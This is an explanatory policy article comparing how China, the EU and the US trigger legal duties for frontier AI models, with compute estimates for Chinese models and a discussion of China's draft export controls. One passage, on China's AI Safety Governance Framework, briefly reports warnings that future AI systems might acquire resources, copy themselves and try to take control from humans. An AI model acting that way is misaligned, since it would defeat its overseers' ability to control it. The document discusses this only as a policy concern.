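# Should China regulate frontier AI by training-compute thresholds, as the EU and the US do?

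## What triggers legal duties for AI models in China, the EU and the US?

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule under which duties begin once the computation used to train an AI model passes a set amount. The European Union adopted one in 2024 and California in 2025. Both apply it to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. China, whose companies also train very large models, has no such rule for safety. Its binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public, whatever the size of the model. Chinese scholars, standards bodies and foreign analysts have been discussing whether Beijing should add a compute threshold. In October 2026, two Chinese ministries included a figure of 10^26 operations in a draft export-control list, but that draft covers exports, and domestic duties still depend on whether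 a service is offered to the public.

### What the thresholds count

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a chip. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second.

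Engineers estimate a language model's training compute with a rule of thumb, multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 2.5×10^11 × 2×10^13, or 3×10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4×10^14 operations a second would need about three months to train it.

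Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, an inspector can check it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms, since only very expensive runs reach it. The same article recommends using compute only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, because it tracks capability loosely. There is also no agreed way to count compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of general data. The EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so a run that a company reports as 9×10^24 FLOP may well count as more than 10^25 under EU law.

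### China: duties begin with a public service

The pattern dates from March 2022, when China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. They cover software that generates content, personalises feeds, ranks items, filters searches or schedules work. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a provider must file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment only if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from a 2018 regulation by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of online content. That regulation covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can move people to act together.

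The April 2023 draft of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services would have required a security assessment for every generative AI service open to the public. Article 17 of the final version, in force since 15 August 2023, limits the duty to services with public opinion attributes or mobilisation capacity (Library of Congress, 2023), a phrase carried over from earlier rules. A general chatbot that anyone can sign up for would be hard to exclude from that description.

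Under Article 2, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China, according to the English text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it publicly, and the exemption has no size limit. Some duties also cover how a company trains its models, but only if it later offers a service to the public. Article 7 requires lawful sources for data and base models, respect for intellectual property, and consent for personal information.

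A provider inside the boundary faces two procedures, which English-language accounts often run together.

Algorithm filing is the older and less demanding of the two requirements. Within ten working days of launch, the provider enters details of the algorithm and its datasets in an online registry, along with a security self-assessment. The registry publishes a short version of the filing.

Generative AI registration comes before launch and works more like a licence. The provider applies to the CAC's provincial office with its security assessment, list of blocked keywords, data-labelling rules and bank of test questions. The office tests the model and passes the file to the national CAC. The CAC calls this process 备案 ("filing"), which explains much of the confusion about it. An app that merely calls an already registered model through an API (a software connection to someone else's model)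 needs only a listing with the local office.

The tests come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It issued its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* as a technical document in early 2024, and a version of that text became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The 2024 text requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions about content risks, from which testers draw at least 1,000. The pass mark is 90 percent. Sheehan (2026) also reports this figure in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, and gives "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination as examples of the topics. In a second test, the model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to decline and at most 5 percent of those it ought to answer. A developer could pass both tests without anyone measuring whether the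 model can help to build a weapon or break into a power grid.

By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 1,245 generative AI services and its local offices had listed 955 applications, according to its notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The newest batch of 133 registrations includes three services that run on mobile phones, with models small enough to fit on a handset. These models are far below any compute threshold under discussion, but the services are registered because the public uses them.

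### Why China regulates the service

Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest explanation in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He traces the rules to their political origins and finds that each grew out of a concern with information control. The phrase "algorithmic recommendation" entered state media in 2017, during a Communist Party backlash against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms decide what readers saw. The party feared losing its power to set the public agenda. The CAC exists to control online content, so it took the lead and wrote rules that apply at the point where content reaches people.

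China also wrote its rules for one kind of application at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms came first, then rules on "deep synthesis" (a term Tencent promoted as a milder name for deepfakes), then rules on generative AI. Sheehan calls this approach vertical and iterative: when a regulation proves too narrow, the CAC issues another and reuses the tools it already has. The deep synthesis rules, which became final five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, already covered most generated text and images. The CAC judged them inadequate for chatbots and released a new draft by April 2023 that used the same algorithm registry.

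In Sheehan's account, Chinese AI regulation starts when a change in the world raises a problem, which party ideology then frames. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over solutions, and ministries turn some of their ideas into rules. For example, reporting and academic work on how food-delivery couriers were treated led to clauses on algorithmic scheduling. The CAC drafts the rules, often with experts from institutes under other ministries, and then brings those ministries in as co-signatories. A proposal for compute thresholds that today appears only in a scholar's paper or a think tank's report may therefore be at an early stage of this process, though most such proposals never become rules.

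Sheehan's 2023 account explains why China adopted the service-based trigger better than why it has kept it. The account suggests that China never considered and rejected a compute threshold. The Interim Measures appeared in July 2023, three months before any government put such a threshold into effect. Sheehan also doubted that the CAC would remain the lead regulator once regulation moved beyond content to subjects such as frontier research, where it has less expertise.

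Sheehan reported in 2026 that some Chinese companies looked at the requirements for public services and moved to industrial applications instead. Firms could be expected to respond this way to a rule that depends on who the users are.

### The EU: a presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The lower tier covers almost any sizeable model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the working test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

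Training compute is the main trigger for the upper tier, which covers models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones despite the compute, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

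The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The duty can therefore arise before training begins. The reason given in Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, is that training on this scale takes a good deal of planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a developer knows early whether the model will cross the threshold.

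The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the list of factors in Annex XIII, which includes parameters, data, compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The EU therefore also considers a model's reach, which matters most in Chinese law. Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, which it can do without new legislation.

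Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Developers who publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) under an open licence are exempt from some lower-tier paperwork, but not from any of these duties.

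The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to ease compliance, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this trigger. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes later deadlines for "high-risk" systems, some now December 2027, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. The European Commission's text of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks each Omnibus amendment, and there are none in Article 51.

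Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order measures to reduce risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the preferred tool and formal powers as the fallback if talks fail. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

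### The United States: state law at 10^26 FLOP

The US was the first to put a compute threshold into effect. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold the EU later adopted. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

Nothing general has replaced the revoked executive order at federal level. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) tabulates threshold regimes as of September 2026, leaving out state laws, and marks the EU's as in force and the executive order's as revoked, with no federal successor. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary programme for testing powerful models, in which companies may give the government access thirty days before public release. An earlier version had ninety days, and Trump cancelled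 its signing at the last moment because, he told reporters, he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Sheehan wrote the day after the June order was signed that the mechanics of the testing were still unclear.

The binding American rules come from the states. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Any developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A well-funded start-up with few sales therefore avoids the heavier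 duties, even if its model is as capable as any other.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same design. The legislature's original bill relied on training cost as well as compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought its definitions close to California's and set a start date of 1 January 2027. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The governor of Illinois also signed an AI safety act in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所.

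### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue operates in China, the EU and the US. It trains a model using 3×10^25 FLOP, planning from the start to sell in Europe. It uses the model in-house for some months, then sells access to businesses, then opens a public chatbot. The table shows which legal duties each step triggers under the laws above.

| Step | China | EU | California (SB 53) |
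|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing under the Interim Measures | Notice to the Commission, due as soon as the company knows the model will pass 10^25; other duties open to dispute | Nothing |
| Sale to businesses | Depends on whether the customers serve the public | All systemic-risk duties | Nothing |
| Public chatbot | Security assessment and registration before launch, algorithm filing, labels on generated content | The same duties, plus a notice to users that they are dealing with an AI | Nothing |

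The European entry for internal use is the least settled. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls the question open and sets out a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, the Act covers a general-purpose model only once its provider places it on the market, and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo finds the broad reading more persuasive. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, and companies rarely run a frontier model in-house without building it into such a system.

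The European Commission takes a middle position in its guidelines, which don't bind the courts. Internal use counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A model that writes code for the company's commercial software would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only helps researchers design the next one would qualify, and many safety researchers worry most about this use.

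In China, it is unclear when selling a model to businesses triggers legal duties. Article 22 of the Interim Measures counts provision through an API as a generative AI service, but Article 2 exempts services that aren't offered to the public. A bank that uses the model to sort its own loan files seems to be exempt. If the bank puts the model behind a chat window for its customers, the Measures apply, and the bank can use the short local listing only if the developer has registered the underlying model. 解 and colleagues note that the deep synthesis rules also require an algorithm filing from companies that supply the technology behind a service with public opinion attributes. A customer's use of a model can therefore change the developer's duties, even if the model stays the same.

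Under European law, duties change less at these steps. Customers who fine-tune the model don't become providers unless they use more than a third of its original training compute, in this case more than 10^25 FLOP. Releasing the model as a public chatbot adds only a disclosure rule, which took effect in August 2026 and applies to chatbots of any size. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this rule.

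If the company instead trains the model with 2×10^26 FLOP, its EU duties stay the same, because the model had already passed the only threshold that counts there. In California, the larger model brings new duties, starting with internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use of [their] frontier models", as quoted by Pistillo, and to send regular summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Selling the model to businesses then requires a transparency report, and launching the public chatbot adds no further duties under that law. In China, the extra compute changes nothing at any of the three steps, and the company could use the larger model in-house indefinitely without a filing, a registration or a test under the Interim Measures.

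## Has China begun to define frontier models in its own rules?

China has set a numerical threshold for frontier models once, in a draft list of technologies that companies could not transfer abroad without a licence. Its domestic safety work has produced none. Ministries, legal scholars and standards experts mostly classify AI by its use, sometimes by its number of users, and occasionally by compute, though without giving a figure.

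### The comprehensive AI law

In 2023 and 2024, the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing for the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. In 2025 it dropped the bill and promised only to move ahead with legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, AI legislation appears in the NPC's own work plans for 2025 and 2026. The subject is therefore still under consideration, but no government body has published a draft.

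The National People's Congress has so far passed only one article on AI. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and supervision. It places no detailed duties on companies. Its main use may be to support later rules, since a ministry that wanted to regulate frontier models could now cite a statute that mentions AI by name.

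A full law looks further off. Two articles in state media argued against one in April 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. They described conditions as "not ripe" and a systematic AI law as "not advisable", because a statute would be too rigid for technology that changes this fast. This is a strong objection to fixing a compute threshold in a statute, but a much weaker one to a threshold that a ministry can revise.

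Meanwhile the agencies kept issuing narrower rules. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies completed a regulation on AI companions, which covers services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and bans virtual partners for minors. As with the earlier rules, its scope depends entirely on use.

A rule from the same month departs further from the service-based pattern. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions now require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. These requirements can apply to models the public will never use, which the Interim Measures on generative AI do not cover.

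China's rules still don't single out frontier models. Its general science-ethics rules of 2023 reserve an extra review for work such as algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, or highly autonomous decision systems in settings that endanger health or safety. A laboratory couldn't tell from its compute budget whether a project belongs in either group. The laboratory's own committee, or a service centre it hires, carries out the first review, so an outside regulator may never examine the model.

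### What the scholars' drafts count

Several groups of Chinese legal academics have drafted AI laws. These drafts have no official force, but ministries sometimes adopt scholars' ideas, and the drafts are the best evidence of how a Chinese statute might identify the most dangerous systems.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first version of its model AI law in 2023. Developers and providers would need a permit for any AI product or service on a "negative list", and would only have to file details of the others. The government would compile the list by weighing a product's importance to the economy and society against the harm that an attack on it or misuse of it could cause. CASS also proposed special duties for developers of foundation models (large general models on which other companies build), including oversight by a body made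 up mainly of outsiders, but set no minimum size at which those duties would apply.

A March 2024 draft from a group at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) came closer to a compute threshold. It creates a class of "critical AI" with heavier duties. Systems can enter this class through their use, for example in critical infrastructure, or through their effect on important personal rights. Foundation models can also enter it by reaching a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use, but the draft leaves that level blank. These criteria treat a model as important either for how it was built or for how widely it is used, so a modest model with 200 million users could qualify, as could a huge unreleased one.

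The Nanjing University group, whose lead author is Chen Kun, released an "AI Basic Law" on 9 April 2026. It is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the other two. Article 25 bans certain uses, including large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Article 26 defines high-risk activities mostly by sector, including critical infrastructure, courts, education, employment, finance and healthcare.

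One clause of Article 26 concerns capability. According to AI Safety in China, it covers systems that can make decisions automatically, produce deepfakes and other synthetic content, mobilise society, or spread material on a large scale or across borders, where this could create systemic risk. The EU also uses the term "systemic risk", but the capabilities listed here are quite different from those that worry frontier-safety researchers. Most involve spreading content or mobilising people, which are also the concerns that shaped the CAC's rules. The clause would be a poor fit for a model that could help someone design a pathogen but didn't spread content or mobilise people.

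Chen has argued for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk regulation, innovation and the public sector's use of AI. A compute figure would belong in the risk statute or in ministry rules under it, so its absence from the basic law is weak evidence of what the Nanjing scholars think about thresholds. The CUPL draft is better evidence because its drafters considered compute and included it. Work of this kind continues, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* again listed "expert draft AI Laws" among its subjects on 15 October 2026.

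### How the safety framework grades risk

TC260, the committee whose tests a chatbot must pass before launch, has also published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

Version 1.0, from September 2024, separated risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed data or opaque models, from risks that arise in use. It recommended classifying AI systems by their features, functions and settings, and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold or that operate in specific industries. This is an early official endorsement of something like a compute threshold, written by experts who work closely with the CAC. Version 1.0 gave no figure for the threshold and no method for measuring reasoning capacity.

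The same version already covered the extreme risks that Western governments cite to defend thresholds. It warned that AI could lower the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans.

A year later, in version 2.0, TC260 turned the general idea of classification into a grading scheme with five levels, from low risk to extremely serious risk. Assessors grade a system by where people apply it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Only the intelligence factor directly concerns what a frontier model can do, since the other two concern deployment. A very capable model with no users is therefore harder to grade than a mediocre one that runs a power grid. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and expanded the warnings about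 weapons knowledge.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump. A few days earlier, Concordia AI's 10 September issue reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. The people who write China's rules have clearly become concerned about frontier risks, but the conditions that trigger legal obligations have changed much less.

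TC260's guidance can gain force over time, though, as its chatbot tests did when they became a national standard. A grading scheme could also gain force if a regulator tied a duty to one of its levels.

TC260's next standards are more likely to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, than large models as such. According to AI Safety in China, the committee published a report on agents in spring 2026 that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. One of the eight would classify agents' security by application. The report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy.

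### The export draft and its three tests

The only official Chinese text with a compute figure is a proposal on export controls. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM; 商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

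荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗, gives the conditions for large models. The core technology of a model would fall under restriction if the model meets any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a globally leading level, defined as a place in the top ten.

The draft combines measures of input, size and results. A model has to meet only one of them, so a model trained efficiently still falls under the definition if it ranks among the world's best.

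Under other entries in the list, ministries would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of models trained on "important data", both categories in Chinese data law. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV's account 玉渊谭天, points out that these conditions apply to models of any size. Two entries directly concern dangerous abilities. They would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI.

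The ministries' criteria for agents are much more detailed. 荣 reports that agent technology would be restricted if it can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80 percent accuracy in breaking down the work and 90 percent of the subtasks completed. It would also be restricted if it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools, also with minimum scores. An agent that performs well and mainly serves the military, critical infrastructure or core government work would move from the restricted list to the banned one. Chinese officials are evidently willing to set numerical tests of capability. These tests may be hard to apply consistently, though, because an agent's success rate depends heavily on which tasks the tester picks.

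### What remains free to leave China

The draft is narrower than its list of technologies suggests. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that the core question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The ministry therefore does not control foreign customers' access to a model through an API, a website or an app, since they receive its answers but not its weights. It also leaves out lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

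The draft also excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Future open-source releases would count as exports, but they would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would let a company proceed almost as soon as it reports. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) opens with this distinction between past and future releases, and the headline of Concordia AI's 29 October analysis includes the phrase "not the end of open weight".

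This was one of the milder options officials had discussed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks, led by MOFCOM, that began in June 2026 and included companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Two lawyers who took part told 玉渊谭天 that the ministries kept adjusting the technical conditions as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

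A registration requirement took effect at once, on 16 October. Companies must register before exporting any technology on the draft list, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control; MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The form covers the parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, completed registration within a week and went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the requirement lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect.

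### Kimi K3 under the draft

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, passes the parameter test by a wide margin and, judging by its benchmark rankings, the top-ten test as well. AKE Group's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing, puts the model's size at 2.8 trillion parameters and reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks.

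K3 probably fails the compute test. The usual formula for training compute counts only the parameters that are active for each token, and many very large models use a small share of their parameters at a time. Moonshot's K2, from 2025, had a trillion parameters and used 32 billion per token. If K3 keeps the same proportion, with about 90 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, its training compute was 6 × 9×10^10 × 3×10^13, or roughly 1.6×10^25 FLOP. Both inputs are assumptions, but the result is well below 10^26 FLOP. To reach that level on the same amount of data, K3 would need more than 550 billion active parameters.

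According to available estimates, no released Chinese model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. 荣's review of the leading models is consistent with this, since each one qualifies as a frontier model by its parameter count or ranking rather than its training compute.

| Model | Parameters | Test that it meets | Weights | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Parameters and rank | Open | Published version exempt |
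| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | Open version exists | Open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | Closed | Licence needed to transfer the technology abroad |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Rank | Open | Published version exempt |

For now, adding the compute figure to the other two tests doesn't change which models the draft covers. The figure will matter when a Chinese company trains a much larger model. The draft most affects closed models such as ERNIE 5.0. It may still control some of the technology behind an open model, because the exemption covers only what has become public, and a developer can publish weights while keeping its training methods secret.

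The top-ten test has a practical weakness, though it does not affect K3. Which model ranks tenth depends on the benchmark and on whether the ranking lists model families or individual models, since one company may hold several places in a list of individual models. A developer near the boundary could gain or lose a licensing duty because a rival released a new model.

### A licence to export is a weak safety rule

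Among American rules, the draft most resembles an export control, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, rather than California's SB 53. In January 2025 the framework placed controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. 玉渊谭天 contrasts the two approaches because the American one sorted countries by how much Washington trusted them, while the Chinese draft is formally neutral about destination. But both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and exempt open models. MOFCOM told reporters that China had drawn on "international practice", according to the Q&A in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

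Under the Chinese draft, the duty begins when technology crosses the border. A company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, use it internally or sell it across China, and have no duty to MOFCOM under the draft. The draft's model tests don't require a developer to check for dangerous capabilities, secure the weights against theft or report an accident. The draft is also more lenient on open release, where a safety rule would be stricter. It grants an automatic licence for publishing weights, the form of release that is hardest to undo, while a sale to one identifiable foreign buyer may need full review.

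Those choices make sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. 荣 traces the draft to the case of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. The registration duty for companies that come under foreign control fits that case closely.

Safety is one of the official reasons. The ministry's spokesperson cited preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, and the entry on malicious code fits that purpose. The general tests for large models fit it less well, because rank and size measure a model's value at least as much as its danger.

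The draft still matters for domestic regulation, mainly because applying its 10^26 test would require MOFCOM to have a method for counting compute and companies to keep records that an official can check. The CAC could later use both. The ministries have also promised to revise the catalogue as technology advances and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which answers part of the complaint that law is too rigid for AI.

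The precedent is limited because MOFCOM's security and control bureau, which handles trade, chose the figure to decide which technologies China should keep. To justify using the same figure, the CAC or another safety regulator would have to show that models above it pose dangers within China that smaller models don't.

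## Would a compute threshold pick out the right models in China?

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably miss every model that Chinese companies have released so far. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would catch several of the leading ones, though for at least one, that depends on numbers that outsiders have to guess. How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for.

### The case for counting compute

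The standard defence of compute thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and will rely on them in more places. These correlations are all imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

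Compute thresholds have mostly practical advantages. Compute is easy to estimate before training. It is also hard to game, because using less to stay under a threshold makes the model worse, whereas a developer might lower its score on a benchmark without losing much capability. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design. A high threshold spares small developers because training runs above it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic prices.

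Under the proposal, the threshold would serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The proposal compares this threshold to the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users. That user count identifies platforms worth examining but doesn't measure how harmful they are.

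California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned an expert group in September 2024. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises governments to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing a threshold, and to keep the ability to change the number or replace the metric.

A compute threshold can flag a harmless model, in which case the developer pays for some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious mistake, because nobody then has to run the tests that would have revealed the danger. The evidence suggests that most of a threshold's mistakes in China would be of this second kind.

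### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good test case because its developer published the necessary figures. It is a "mixture of experts" model, in which only part of the network works on each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. The usual formula gives:

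6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26.

DeepSeek's hardware figures allow a rough check of the 3.3×10^24 FLOP total. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, so each chip would have had to sustain about 3.4×10^14 operations a second to reach that total. This is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for a large run. An inspector with access to a company's usage logs could do the same calculation.

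The estimate depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Someone who put all 671 billion into the formula would get 6×10^25 FLOP and conclude that the model was well over the EU threshold. A Chinese rule would need to specify a counting method, or companies and officials could disagree by a factor of eighteen about the same model's training compute.

On DeepSeek's own evaluations, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time. Developers' own tests deserve some caution, but outsiders also ranked Chinese models of this size near the top. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues, who endorse thresholds, listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B as an example of a frontier model. A model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, three and a half times what DeepSeek used, so QwQ-32B almost certainly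 fell below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

### The Chinese models of 2026

Chinese models have grown since then. The low estimates below use 30 trillion training tokens and K2's share of active parameters (3.2 percent) for all the leading models, as already assumed for Kimi K3. The high estimates use DeepSeek-V3's share (5.5 percent) instead.

| Model | Total parameters | Low estimate (FLOP) | High estimate (FLOP) |
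|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.6×10^25 | 2.8×10^25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 | at least 2 trillion | 1.2×10^25 | 2.0×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.9×10^25 | 1.6×10^25 |

These estimates are illustrative, rest on assumptions and cover only pre-training, but the conclusion about 10^26 is fairly robust. If Moonshot had used as much compute for later training as for pre-training, the high estimate for K3 would double to 5.6×10^25, which is still well below 10^26. The conclusion about 10^25 is fragile because DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls above or below that threshold depending on the active share, and with half as many tokens the low estimates for all four models would fall below it.

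### Efficiency lowers the bar every year

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If a given capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after t years it takes 10^26 / 6^t:

- after one year, about 1.7×10^25 FLOP;
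- after two years, about 2.8×10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for V3.

At this rate, a capability moves from the Californian threshold to the European one in about fifteen months.

The sixfold figure may not apply equally to all developers. Many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory with little compute would then gain less than the average suggests. This makes very small developers somewhat less of a concern, but the leading Chinese companies already train at around 10^25 FLOP, where large gains are available.

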